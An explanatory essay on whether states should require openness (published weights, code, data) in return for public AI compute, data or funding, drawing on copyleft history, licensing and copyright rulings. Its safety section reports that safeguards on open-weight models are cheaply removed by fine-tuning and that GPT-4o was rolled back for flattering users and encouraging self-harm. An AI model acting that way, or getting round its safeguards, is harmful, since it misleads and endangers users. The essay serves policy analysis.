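# Requiring openness in return for public data, compute or funding for AI, and what it costs in safety

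## What does it mean to make public resources conditional on openness?

An openness condition requires those who receive a public resource to publish something they make with it. In artificial intelligence, the resource may be data, computing time or money that a state supplies or a community holds in common, and the recipient may have to publish anything from a research paper to a finished model. Research funders have long asked the scientists they pay to publish their results. Some software licences let anyone use and change a program, provided that the versions they distribute carry the same freedoms. Programmers call this rule copyleft, and people who license text, images and data call it share-alike. Both practices rest on reciprocity, the principle that those who benefit from a shared resource should contribute something back.

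A finished AI model doesn't fit this tradition well. People don't read it as they would a research finding, and although it runs on a computer like software, nobody wrote most of it.

### What training consumes

Developers train an AI model, such as the ones behind chatbots, by running a program on enormous quantities of text, images or other data. The program adjusts billions of numbers, step by step, until its outputs fit the data. These numbers are the model's weights, and whoever has them can run and alter the model. Training needs a great many specialised chips. For the most capable systems, it can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment prepared for governments.

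The public already supplies some of the data, compute and funding for AI. Government agencies hold scientific archives and public health records. *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, proposes these as a curated alternative to the unvetted web pages that many developers train on. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, belongs to no state, but anyone can use it. States also own supercomputers or buy cloud computing time for researchers, and they give out grants and subsidies.

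Suppose a state offers a laboratory a million GPU-hours of public computing time. A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip developers use to train models. A thousand GPUs running continuously would use this up in about six weeks. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of an Nvidia H100, a widely used GPU, at roughly $25,000, so buying a thousand would cost about $25 million before servers, electricity and staff. A million GPU-hours would not be enough to train one of the most expensive models in the world, but it would be enough to produce a useful one, especially if the laboratory improved a model that somebody else had already published.

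### What there is to publish

After six weeks the laboratory could give back several things. It could write a paper on its methods and results, and document where its data came from and how the model did in tests. It could publish the training code that produced the weights and the inference code that runs the finished model, which is much less revealing. It could also publish the training data, if it has the right to, and the weights.

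These don't form a ladder, because a developer can publish any one of them and keep the others. Nobel and colleagues went through the public documentation of leading models of 2024 and 2025, component by component, and found some odd combinations. A few of their rows:

| Model | Training data | Training code | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | private | private | private |
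| Llama 4 (Meta) | private | private | public, restrictive licence |
| DeepSeek R1 | private | private | public, permissive licence |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | partly open | public, permissive licence | public, permissive licence |

Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 and Nemotron-4 are open-weight models, meaning that anyone may download their weights, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. Open-source AI is a stricter category, in which the developer releases the weights, the code and enough information about the data for others to use, study, modify and share the model freely. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), James Landay, a computer scientist who helps run Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, associates open weights with the question "Can I run this?" and open source with whether you can trust the model and build on it.

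The best-known attempt to define the stricter category is the Open Source AI Definition 1.0, released in October 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Under it, recipients must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". When volunteers tried the definition out on existing models, Pythia (from the non-profit EleutherAI), OLMo (from the research institute AI2) and three others passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed.

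Many critics think the Open Source AI Definition is still too lax, because a developer need not hand over all the training data. It must share whatever the law lets it share, tell people where to find or buy the rest, and describe in detail what it can't pass on, such as patient records. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* argues that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and keep it out of medicine. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, replied that the public can't reproduce a system without its training sets, and that the Initiative had compromised because it wanted a definition that some existing system could meet. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?*, objects that for a neural network "the training data is the source code". The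 Free Software Foundation, which upholds the older and stricter idea of free software, says a medical model that withholds patient data is not free, but using it may be excusable. Kühn is right about reproducibility, and the Initiative more or less concedes this when it says that its definition enables full reproducibility without mandating it. If a funding contract just says "open source", the laboratory and the state may disagree about whether the laboratory must share its training data.

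The quarrel over data has drawn attention away from a feature that matters more for safety. Freedom to use a system "for any purpose" leaves no room for a licence that forbids harmful uses, and the Initiative treats responsible development as a separate conversation. So a state that asks for open-source AI in the strict sense is also asking the laboratory to drop any such restriction. (A licence clause was never likely to stop a determined criminal, but it does give the developer something to enforce against a company.)

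Loose wording also allows openwashing, which means calling a model open while withholding what the word normally includes. Nobel and colleagues cite a survey of 40 text generators whose makers described them as open, in which roughly the least open third shared the weights and little else. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open-source software, told FOSS Force (2025) that the AI definition was supposed to reduce openwashing and that a year later it was still the problem. An openness condition increases the incentive to openwash, because the label then brings computing time as well as a good reputation.

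### Required, scored or priced

There are three forms that the condition on the laboratory's million hours could take. The numbers here are invented, like the laboratory.

The bluntest way to make public resources conditional on openness is to make it a requirement for entry. For example, a laboratory gets no computing hours unless it promises to publish its weights and training code within six months of finishing a model. This rule is simple to explain and treats everybody alike, but it turns away any developer who can't make the promise, perhaps because its investors expect it to sell the model.

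A state that finds a fixed requirement too rigid can instead score openness when it selects applicants. For example, a panel might award up to 80 points for scientific merit and up to 20 for what the applicant will publish. A laboratory that plans to keep its model weights private can still win, but only if its science is much stronger than its rivals'. If it earns 70 points for merit and none for openness, it loses to a rival that earns 55 for merit and 20 for promising to publish everything. Where computing hours are scarce, applicants will learn to promise full publication, and the scoring will then work much like a requirement.

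The state can also build the condition into the price, by giving free compute to laboratories that publish their model weights and charging others $2 an hour. A laboratory that uses a million hours would then pay $2 million to keep its weights private. A rich company would probably pay. If it did, the public would get its return in cash, and the state would learn that secrecy is worth at least $2 million to the company.

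The form of the condition matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose the laboratory's own tests show in the fifth week that the model gives real help to someone trying to break into computer systems. Under the priced condition, the laboratory can pay the $2 million and keep the weights to itself. If it won its hours through a requirement or a score, it promised to publish before it knew what the model could do, and withholding the weights would breach its contract. It needs a safety exception, a clause that lets or obliges a recipient to withhold something it would otherwise have to publish, because publishing it would be dangerous.

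### Why weights are different

Requiring only a paper seldom raises this problem so sharply. A paper describes how the laboratory did something, but readers still need data, chips and skill to do it themselves. Anyone who downloads the weights, by contrast, has the model itself without spending any of the million hours that went into it.

Users still need hardware to run an open-weight model. Solaiman and colleagues note that some smaller models run on a personal computer, but they calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, takes at least eight H100 GPUs, or about $200,000 of hardware. Users can rent the hardware instead of buying it.

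Open-source software is a closer comparison, and people who favour open models rely on it heavily. But as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argued in *Open-Access AI* (2024), outsiders can read open-source code, work out why it fails and send the project a correction, which they can't do with weights alone. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, but they can't rebuild it or change its basic design without the original data. Outsiders can therefore use a model with published weights just as well as they can use open-source software, but they understand much less about how it works.

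Nobody can recall copied model weights, just as nobody can recall a copied paper or program. This is more serious for weights because of the range of things a copied model can do and how little the developer can do about it afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own computers, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI could take down its own page, but the copies would still work.

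Users can also remove the safeguards. Companies that run their own models usually use filters to catch dangerous requests and answers, but someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave the filters out. The model's trained habit of refusing such requests is only slightly harder to remove. Nobel and colleagues put the cost at under $200. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the work laborious. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising, because it leaves less for fine-tuning to bring back. In some experiments this greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, but one on gpt-oss found the filtering ineffective.

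The developer also cannot see who is using the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists some partial substitutes. A developer can hide identifying marks in a model or its output, monitor publicly posted altered versions, or study abuse of similar company-hosted models and guess that the same happens elsewhere. None of these would let the developer see someone using the model privately on their own machine.

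All of this changes when the developer keeps the weights and lets people send requests to the model over the internet. The developer can then watch usage, limit its rate, investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards, or shut the model down, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Structured access means deliberately using such a controlled channel so that people can use or study a model without getting the weights. The laboratory could offer structured access to any researcher who asked and still fail a condition that required it to publish weights.

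Structured access also has drawbacks. Solaiman and colleagues point out that the provider may change the model without notice, and that people with sensitive data may not want a company reading their requests. Everyone can also lose access at once. In 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline under an export-control order. Landay sees this as a preview of how access to closed models could become a bargaining chip between states. Nobody could have done this to a model whose weights were already on people's own machines, which is what attracts some users to open weights and worries others.

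Few of those who worry about openness want to close every model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would keep weights open in its two lower tiers and withhold them only in the third, at the frontier. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also argues for allowing release where it is safe and deferring it where it isn't. This approach, called tiered release, bases how openly a developer releases a model on how dangerous its tested capabilities are. It goes together with the idea of marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Releasing a model's weights may add a lot of danger if nothing like it is available, but it adds little if an equally capable model has been free to download for a year, even if misuse of the model could do real damage.

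Should a state that supplies data, computing time or money for AI require openness in return, even though the most useful form of openness can't be reversed? If so, how can it word the requirement so that the public gets a return and no laboratory has to release a model it has good reason to think dangerous?

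## Why do supporters say the public is owed something back?

Supporters of openness conditions often point to copyleft, which has required people to give something back for decades with no funding agency behind it. In 1983 Richard Stallman started the GNU Project to write a complete free operating system, and he later wrote the GNU General Public Licence (GPL) for its programs. According to the GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?*, if he had put the programs in the public domain instead, a company could have made a few changes and sold the result as a closed product, and its customers would have lost the freedoms he meant them to have.

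### How copyleft works

Under the GPL, the author keeps the copyright. Copyright law forbids others to copy or change a program without the owner's permission, so the owner can set conditions on that permission. The GPL lets everyone run the program for any purpose, study it, change it and share it "with anyone, or no one", in the words of Moglen and Choudhary's *Software Freedom Law Center Guide to GPL Compliance* (2014).

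The duty begins when someone distributes the program. Anyone who passes on a copy, changed or not, must do so under the GPL and supply the source code, the text that programmers write and a computer translates into a running program. Each new recipient gets a licence directly from the original authors. A distributor who breaks the terms loses permission to copy the program, but people who already received copies from them keep their rights.

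A programmer may want to share her improvements to a program under the GPL, a copyleft license, while her company would rather sell them as a closed product. The company can't legally sell a closed version. The GNU Project reports that companies in this position usually release the improved version rather than throw it away, and it credits this incentive for the existence of the GNU C++ compiler.

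Under the GPL, a developer can improve a program and run it on her own server without sharing the source code, because people who use it over the internet never receive a copy. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007) requires developers who modify a covered program and run it on a public server to offer their version's source code to the people who use it there. Most people use AI models through a company's servers, so this is the closest that software licensing comes to their situation.

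### The Linksys router

In *Linksys WRT54G and the GPL*, Miklas (2003) told the developers of Linux that he had found their work in a home wireless router. Linux is an operating-system core covered by Stallman's licence, the GPL. Miklas didn't own the router, but he had downloaded a software update for it from the Linksys website and found that it contained Linux and a second GPL program, BusyBox, with no source code available.

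After public pressure, Linksys put up a page of source code. That September, Miklas's *Linksys WRT54G* (2003), which nine other developers also signed, showed that nobody could rebuild the router's software from that code. The build tools failed when a user enabled networking, and the code lacked functions that the wireless driver needed. The Free Software Foundation gathered a coalition of copyright holders, and by early 2004 they had made Linksys publish nearly everything the licence required, according to *The Strategic GPL Enforcement Initiative* by the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that enforces the GPL.

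In January 2004 volunteers began to build OpenWrt, replacement software for routers, from the Linksys code. They have since adapted it to almost every major wireless router and were still releasing new versions in July 2026. Linksys had sold a closed product, and the public got back a tool that volunteers have kept improving.

This was a best case, though. The Free Software Foundation sued Cisco, which owned Linksys, in December 2008. Cisco settled, agreeing to appoint a director to oversee Linksys's compliance and to make a payment, according to the Software Freedom Law Center's *FSF and Cisco Settle GPL Dispute* (2009). The Conservancy, writing in about 2020, said that most major makers of such devices were ignoring the GPL, and that projects like OpenWrt seldom follow even when a company publishes its code.

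### Carrying the rule over to AI

A state that offers computing time is in a different legal position from Stallman. It doesn't own the copyright in the laboratory's model, so it has to rely on a contract. The contract binds the laboratory but not the people who download the model. They can improve it and keep the improvements private, unless the contract also makes the laboratory publish under a copyleft licence. (Whether a licence on training data can bind the model is a separate legal dispute.)

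In some respects a contract works better than a copyleft licence. Only copyright holders can sue over a breach of the GPL, whereas the state knows exactly who received its computing time and can refuse them more. Copyleft is also getting easier to evade. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes how the maintainer of chardet, a programming library under a copyleft licence, used an AI coding agent in March 2026 to rewrite it in about five working days, then released the result under a permissive licence. A comparison tool found less than 1.3% structural overlap with earlier versions. The library's original author objected, but nobody had taken the matter to court when Hatta wrote. Rewriting code would not release a laboratory from a promise to the state to publish its model.

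For safety, the most important feature of copyleft is that the duty to share begins only when someone distributes the program. A programmer who changes a GPL program can keep the new version private indefinitely. Moglen and Choudhary add that if a court order or another agreement stops someone from passing on all the freedoms, that person may not distribute the program at all. Copyleft therefore always leaves people the option of publishing nothing. Even a company that has already broken the licence can stop distributing the code, as VMware did when the Conservancy pursued it and it eventually complied by removing Linux from its product. A condition that makes a laboratory publish within six months removes this option, and a safety exception would have to restore it.

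The Affero rule would cause a further problem if a state copied it for AI. Any laboratory that offered its model to the public over the internet would have to give its users the weights. The laboratory could publish the weights or withdraw the model, but it could no longer offer structured access.

The public also gets less from weights than it got from the Linksys code. Ten developers could prove that code was incomplete because complete source code can be used to rebuild the program. Hatta thinks this match between the source and the running program was the real basis of copyleft, and that it doesn't hold for AI. A model's weights depend on the data, the training code, the settings, the random numbers used in training, and the software and chips. Someone with all the published materials may still not get the same weights, and nobody can audit a trillion weights by reading them.

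An openly released model is also harder to fix than open-source software. OpenWrt's developers warn that attackers are exploiting severe security holes in old versions of their router software. The developers can't update people's routers themselves, but the owners have good reason to install the update because the holes put them at risk. If a model helps people attack others, an attacker with a copy has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

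So the record of the GPL doesn't settle much about AI, and supporters need arguments that apply to it directly.

### Fair exchange

One argument is that AI models learn from work the public has shared. Volunteers write encyclopaedia articles and post photographs for others to use, and AI developers collect this work in bulk and sell services built with it. Supporters argue that anyone who gains far more than others from a shared resource, and is able to give something back, should do so. Creative Commons, the non-profit that writes the standard licences for sharing text and images, made this argument in April 2025 and listed model weights among the things a developer might give back.

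Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that curating, documenting and hosting data takes limited labour and money, even though using the data doesn't use it up. A company can copy all of Wikipedia, for example, and leave every article as it was. Creative Commons complains that AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, raise server bills, and that contributors get discouraged when they receive no credit. The Data Leverage Newsletter's *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit* adds that chatbots draw readers away from the sites that supplied their training data.

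These harms are real, but publishing a model's weights doesn't fix any of them. It doesn't pay Wikipedia's hosting bill, and a free chatbot draws readers away just as a paid one does.

Creative Commons is an odd source to cite in support of one fixed form of repayment, because it rejects "a mandatory 1:1 exchange" between each individual and the commons. It wants people to give back in whatever way suits the community, including through credit, support for infrastructure and cooperative work on datasets. It was writing about social norms rather than law, so its statement doesn't rule out imposing a condition on a large company.

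Some people who make datasets want something besides openness in return. An essay on Bot Populi, a digital policy site, describes the Nwulite Obodo licence for African language data. Users from developing countries get very permissive terms, while users from richer countries may have to pay royalties, share infrastructure or accept stronger copyleft. The essay criticises ordinary copyleft for letting big companies profit from shared work like everyone else. Published weights would also let them do this. Another Bot Populi essay proposes a levy on commercial AI services instead.

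Fair exchange is a good reason to ask the laboratory for some return and to require it to disclose whose data it used, since nobody can credit or compensate contributors without knowing who they are. But fair exchange is no special reason to demand the model's weights.

### Paying twice

The slogan "public money, public code" comes from a Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) campaign, which nearly 40 organisations and about 6,200 individuals supported in 2017. The campaign's open letter, *Public Money?*, now has the support of 240 organisations and more than 39,000 people.

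Supporters argue that public bodies should publish the software they pay for, because taxpayers fund them and they must spend the money efficiently. If a supplier keeps the code closed, only that supplier can fix the program, and the next public body pays to have much the same one written again. Creative Commons' *Sign the Petition* (2017) backed the campaign for this and said that publicly funded research and teaching materials should be open too. Creative Commons later rejected a mandatory exchange, which is consistent with this position because the public has a stronger claim to a work it paid for than to one that draws on material it contributed.

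But the campaign's demand is narrower than its slogan, covering only software that the state finances for the public sector, such as a tax office's filing system. The laboratory with a million free GPU-hours isn't building anything for the public sector. If it spends $6 million of its own on staff and data, on top of the $2 million of free computing time, the public has paid a quarter of the cost, and it isn't obvious that this should entitle the public to full publication.

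Opponents also say that the public already gets its return through taxes and jobs. The usual reply is that a rival that bought its own chips pays the same taxes, so ordinary taxes can't count as payment for the subsidy. That seems right for tax the laboratory would have paid anyway, but extra tax does count. With a 25% tax on profits, a laboratory given $2 million of free computing hours would return that sum if the hours led to $8 million of profit that it wouldn't otherwise have made. The state can rarely tell whether the hours led to extra profit, and some new models never make a profit. With an openness condition, the public gets something even if the company fails.

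This argument is strongest for things the public paid for in full, such as a dataset funded entirely by a grant or the paper describing a publicly funded experiment. When the public paid for only part of a model, the argument supports a right to use the model without paying again. Hospitals and universities could do that through free structured access, so the argument doesn't require releasing weights that anyone can download.

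### Enclosure

Supporters also fear that without an openness condition, private companies will take a shared resource, improve it and sell a closed version. Users will then move to the better product, leaving fewer people to maintain the shared one. Moglen and Choudhary warn that without copyleft, the closed additions eventually become the state of the art and bury the free program beneath them.

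An opponent can reply that the company has restricted access only to its own additions, since Common Crawl's archive is still free after AI companies have copied it. This is a fair point about data, although a shared resource can also decline because people stop contributing to it. But it doesn't hold for computing time or grant money. While the laboratory uses a thousand public GPUs for six weeks, nobody else can use them, and nobody else can spend the grant money it receives.

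Copyleft is meant to stop enclosure by requiring users to give back the same kind of thing they took. A programmer who improves a free program and distributes it gives back the improved program. Under the same rule, an AI laboratory that cleaned up a public dataset would publish the cleaned version, one that improved public training code would publish the code, and one that fine-tuned someone else's open-weight model would publish the new weights. A laboratory that just trained on public data would have to publish only its improvements to that data, if it had made any.

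Computing time can't be improved and returned, so the enclosure argument doesn't establish what the laboratory should publish in exchange for its million GPU-hours.

### Power and scrutiny

The last argument is that openness gives more people control over AI. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and they decide who may use them and on what terms. If the state helps to train a model and the weights are public, universities, small companies and foreign governments can run and adapt it without asking permission. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) credits the language model BLOOM, which a large collaboration trained on a French public supercomputer, with helping to set off a wave of further open work.

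Tan and colleagues support openness, but they also raise the best objection to this argument, which is that open weights may help the powerful most. Weights are "inert" without hardware, engineers and further training. Closed developers have all of these, and can also absorb the tools and techniques that open projects publish. Tan and colleagues answer that the state should also pay for the hardware that runs open models and for their further training, so that people without either can still use them. This seems right, but it means an openness condition can't spread power cheaply.

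An openness condition may also drive away the strongest applicants. A company that thinks its secrets are worth $50 million won't give them up for $2 million of computing time, which it can buy itself. Supporters can reply that such a company doesn't need the public's help, and that the computing time should go to a university group that couldn't otherwise train a model. Losing rich applicants matters little if the purpose is to spread power, but it matters much more if the state wants the best possible model for, say, designing antibiotics, because the laboratory most able to build it may not apply.

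Of the four arguments, this one best supports releasing the weights themselves, because people who need a company's permission to use a model haven't gained much independence from that company. But releasing the weights gives the same independence to people who want to misuse the model, so the argument conflicts directly with safety.

Researchers who have only the weights can't check a developer's safety claims, according to Tan and colleagues. To let them do so, a laboratory would publish its training code, its test results and a detailed account of its data, or the data itself where the law allowed. Training code can also help others build a dangerous model, but they would still need a million GPU-hours of their own. Researchers who need to look inside the model could study the weights on the laboratory's machines, if the contract gave them a right of access and the laboratory couldn't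 turn away its critics.

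## Can a licence on training data oblige a developer to open its model?

A state that grants computing time can set its terms in a contract. People who share data publicly usually rely on a public licence instead, which anyone accepts by using the work. Wikipedia's text, for example, carries Creative Commons' share-alike licence. If the laboratory with the million GPU-hours trains its model on Wikipedia, must it release the model too?

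A licence on training data probably can't oblige a developer to open its model. To enforce their share-alike licence against a laboratory, Wikipedia's contributors would have to show that it needed their permission to train, that the finished model is an adaptation of their articles, and that the laboratory has shared the model with the public. They would probably fail on at least one of these points in the United States and Europe. The case would be even weaker for much public data. Copyright doesn't protect facts, such as temperature readings, and American law gives no copyright to works of the federal government, so a share-alike licence on a US agency's reports would have no legal basis there.

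### Does training need permission?

To train a model, a laboratory makes copies of text as it downloads it, converts it into a convenient format and loads it into memory. Copyright owners control copying unless the law makes an exception, and Creative Commons licences do not override such exceptions. Under the share-alike licence, where an exception covers a use, "this Public License does not apply". *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training*, a legal primer from Creative Commons, therefore warns creators that copyright law often permits AI training and that the licence conditions then have limited effect.

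In the United States, the relevant exception is fair use, which lets people copy without permission when the purpose, the amount taken and the effect on the owner's market justify it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two rulings from 2025. In a case that authors brought against Anthropic, Judge Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". He did not excuse Anthropic for downloading and keeping pirated books. The company settled that claim for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. In a case against Meta, another judge also found the training transformative, but wrote that authors who proved that AI-generated substitutes were diluting their market might well win. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that thirteen authors later asked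 him to let them appeal.

The first American appeal court to rule on AI training went the other way. Ross Intelligence built a search tool that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. It trained the tool on material derived from headnotes, the summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters writes for its Westlaw service. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the judgment against Ross, calling it an "ordinary copyright case" about a competing product, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, takes the view stated in the title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for protecting the headnotes at all,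 arguing that copyright shouldn't cover wording when there are only a few ways to state a point.

I would guess that the Ross ruling helps volunteers less than it helps publishers.

Ross's tool didn't generate text, and it competed directly with the company whose work it learned from. Wikipedia's contributors give their articles away, so they couldn't claim lost sales in court, though they could claim lost readers and donations. Under current rulings, an American laboratory can probably train on share-alike text it obtained lawfully without following the share-alike condition.

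European Union law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material to find patterns. Article 3 of the 2019 copyright directive covers research organisations, libraries and museums that do scientific research, and owners can't override it by contract. Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies, but lets owners opt out by reserving their rights, for instance with a machine-readable notice on a website. In *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning*, Szkalej and Senftleben (2024) followed share-alike terms through each stage of training under EU law and concluded that, unless owners opt out, developers may train on share-alike works without accepting the share-alike duty.

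Stober and Dornis (2025) argue in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* that generative training differs fundamentally from text and data mining, so neither of the EU's mining exceptions covers it. They acknowledge that the prevailing view is against them, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act also treats the exceptions as relevant to training. If Stober and Dornis are right, European developers need permission to train, and share-alike terms regain their force at the training step.

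The research exception matters especially for openness conditions, because universities are among the most likely applicants for public computing time. A European university could train a model on Wikipedia for research even if every contributor had opted out.

### Is the finished model an adaptation?

Even if a court decided that the laboratory needed permission, the share-alike duty would apply only to what the licence calls adapted material, meaning a modified version of the work, such as a translation, that needs the owner's consent. Szkalej and Senftleben divide training into five stages: collecting the data, converting it, labelling it, running the training, and producing the model. The earlier stages involve copying. But they argue that the finished model is usually just numbers derived from the works, so unless protected parts of the originals "shimmer through", it isn't adapted material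 and copyright gives the owners no rights over it.

The share-alike licence is more effective for datasets. Someone who cleans up share-alike articles and publishes them as a training set is still distributing the articles, so the licence terms apply. Szkalej and Senftleben argue that the original terms stay attached to the text even if cleaning is only a "technical modification", which under the licence never produces adapted material. They add that removing the terms may also cause trouble for developers, because the mining exceptions require lawful access to the works.

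The question is harder when a model has memorised passages from its training data and can repeat them. The EU's highest court has held that an 11-word extract can count as a copy if the words show the author's creative choices. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs, that this was copying, and that the mining exceptions didn't cover it.

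The same month, the High Court in London rejected the claim of Getty Images, a photo agency, that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy of its pictures. The two rulings can be reconciled, because simple prompts had reproduced the lyrics in the Munich case, while the London judge found that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store the pictures. Getty had also dropped its claim about the training because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* explains.

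Wikipedia's contributors could use the Munich reasoning if they got the laboratory's model to reproduce their articles. According to Creative Commons, finding outputs that closely match the original is currently the only way to know that a model has memorised something. But winning wouldn't necessarily force the laboratory to open its model, because a court that finds infringement normally orders the infringer to stop and to pay. The laboratory could also retrain without Wikipedia, or settle, as Anthropic did over the pirated books when it paid the authors and kept its weights private.

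Treating the model as an adaptation of everything it learned from also creates a practical problem. *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) says that strong copyleft licences arguably extend to the model, the training code and any new data, and warns that the licences on other data may forbid this. For example, some programs are available only under version 2 of the GPL and others only under version 3, and the two versions are incompatible. If a model were a derivative of both kinds of code, no licence would satisfy the terms of both versions, and the developer couldn't lawfully distribute the model.

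### Does offering a service count as sharing?

Even if the model were an adaptation, the laboratory could avoid the share-alike duty by keeping the model on its own servers. Creative Commons explains that this condition applies only when someone publicly shares a work or an adaptation of it. A chatbot's users receive only its answers, and the Creative Commons licences have no equivalent of the Affero rule.

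Oddly, this means share-alike doesn't affect a company that sells access to a closed model, because the company hasn't shared the model. But a university group that publishes its weights under a permissive licence would have to switch to a share-alike one if the weights counted as adapted material. Creative Commons suggests that cautious developers put the data's share-alike licence on models they share, but warns that this probably goes further than the law requires.

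### Do the duties reach what the model writes?

Most model outputs carry no share-alike duty. Copyright protects how an idea is expressed, so an answer that uses the facts in a Wikipedia article, or imitates its tone, takes nothing protected. Szkalej and Senftleben think this changes when an output repeats a protected passage. Anyone who shares that output without following the share-alike terms may infringe copyright, even if they don't know where the passage came from.

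They also think the company running the model may share the responsibility. They compare this to EU rulings against The Pirate Bay, an index of pirated files, and against a seller of media players that came with links to illegal streams. In an opinion that doesn't bind the judges, an adviser to the EU's highest court has since suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its chatbot Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

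Copyleft owners have most reason to worry about a model's outputs when those outputs are code. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) tested whether ChatGPT would return code resembling copyleft programs. The surrounding code that a programmer supplied made a significant difference. Even a few routine functions copied from a copyleft program, such as those that only read or set a value, raised the chance that ChatGPT would return something close to that program's other code, although they made no difference for several functions. A programmer who keeps accepting such suggestions may gradually build up copyleft code in a closed product.

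Programmers took this complaint to court over GitHub Copilot and Codex, coding assistants trained on millions of projects from the code-sharing site GitHub. They relied on an American law against removing copyright notices from works. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (September 2026), the Ninth Circuit accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury, which allowed them to sue. But it held that the assistants write new works that never had notices, rather than stripping notices from existing copies. The court refused to consider the programmers' theory about training inputs because they had forfeited it. The appeal also left out their claim that the companies had broken the open-source licences, so the court didn't decide whether a copyleft licence can bind an AI developer.

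Even a complete win over outputs would give owners rights over the repeated passages. It wouldn't give anyone the model.

### Can owners rebuild the duty by contract?

Szkalej and Senftleben propose using the European opt-out as a bargaining tool. An owner would first reserve her rights, so that Article 4 no longer applies to her work, and then offer a new licence that lets any developer train on it, provided the developer puts share-alike terms on the finished model. The developer would be bound by its agreement, whether or not the model contains any of her text. It must impose the terms on anyone who receives the model, and those recipients must impose them on their own users, perhaps by refusing to answer a prompt until the user accepts. A developer who trains without agreeing infringes copyright when it copies the data. In their later article, *Generative AI and Creative Commons Licences*,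 they say the Creative Commons community can either let exceptions prevail and accept that share-alike will matter little in AI, or use the opt-out to extend it.

The plan has several weak points, and the Amsterdam study is candid about most of them:

- The current licences may defeat the opt-out, since they tell users to ignore the terms wherever an exception applies. Creative Commons would have to rewrite them.
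- The contract binds only people who accept it. Someone who copies an AI-generated article from a website has promised nothing.
- Developers can train on other material instead, and owners will struggle to detect those who use theirs without agreeing.
- The opt-out has no effect on a university using Article 3, or on an American company relying on fair use.

Creative Commons hasn't taken up the plan. It reviewed its advice on licences and left it substantially unchanged in *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, published in September 2026. It is working on CC Signals, a separate framework that lets people state their expectations about AI use of their work.

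Opt-outs also burden open developers. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026) found that these developers routinely rely on Article 4 because anyone may use their models commercially. They must then spend scarce money and computing time processing opt-outs that follow no common standard, or risk being sued. If many commons contributors opted out to protect openness, public-interest teams would be affected early.

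The study is unclear about whether the licence would require developers to publish their models, which matters for safety. In one passage, developers may make the model available only to recipients who accept share-alike terms, so a developer could keep a dangerous model private. In another, the licence obliges the developer to make the model available under those terms, which sounds like a duty to publish. Anyone drafting the licence would have to choose between the two, and only the first version would let developers publish nothing, as copyleft does.

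### The Contextual Copyleft AI licence

*The Case for Contextual Copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed proposal for a new licence, a Contextual Copyleft AI licence that programmers could attach to their code. If a developer trained a generative model on that code, the model would count as a derivative work and the developer would have to make its architecture and training data freely available, according to The Drop Times' *Open Source AI Debate Moves Toward Provenance and Reproducibility*. Copyleft would presumably also require anyone distributing the model to pass on the freedom to use and change it, and recipients would need the weights to do so.

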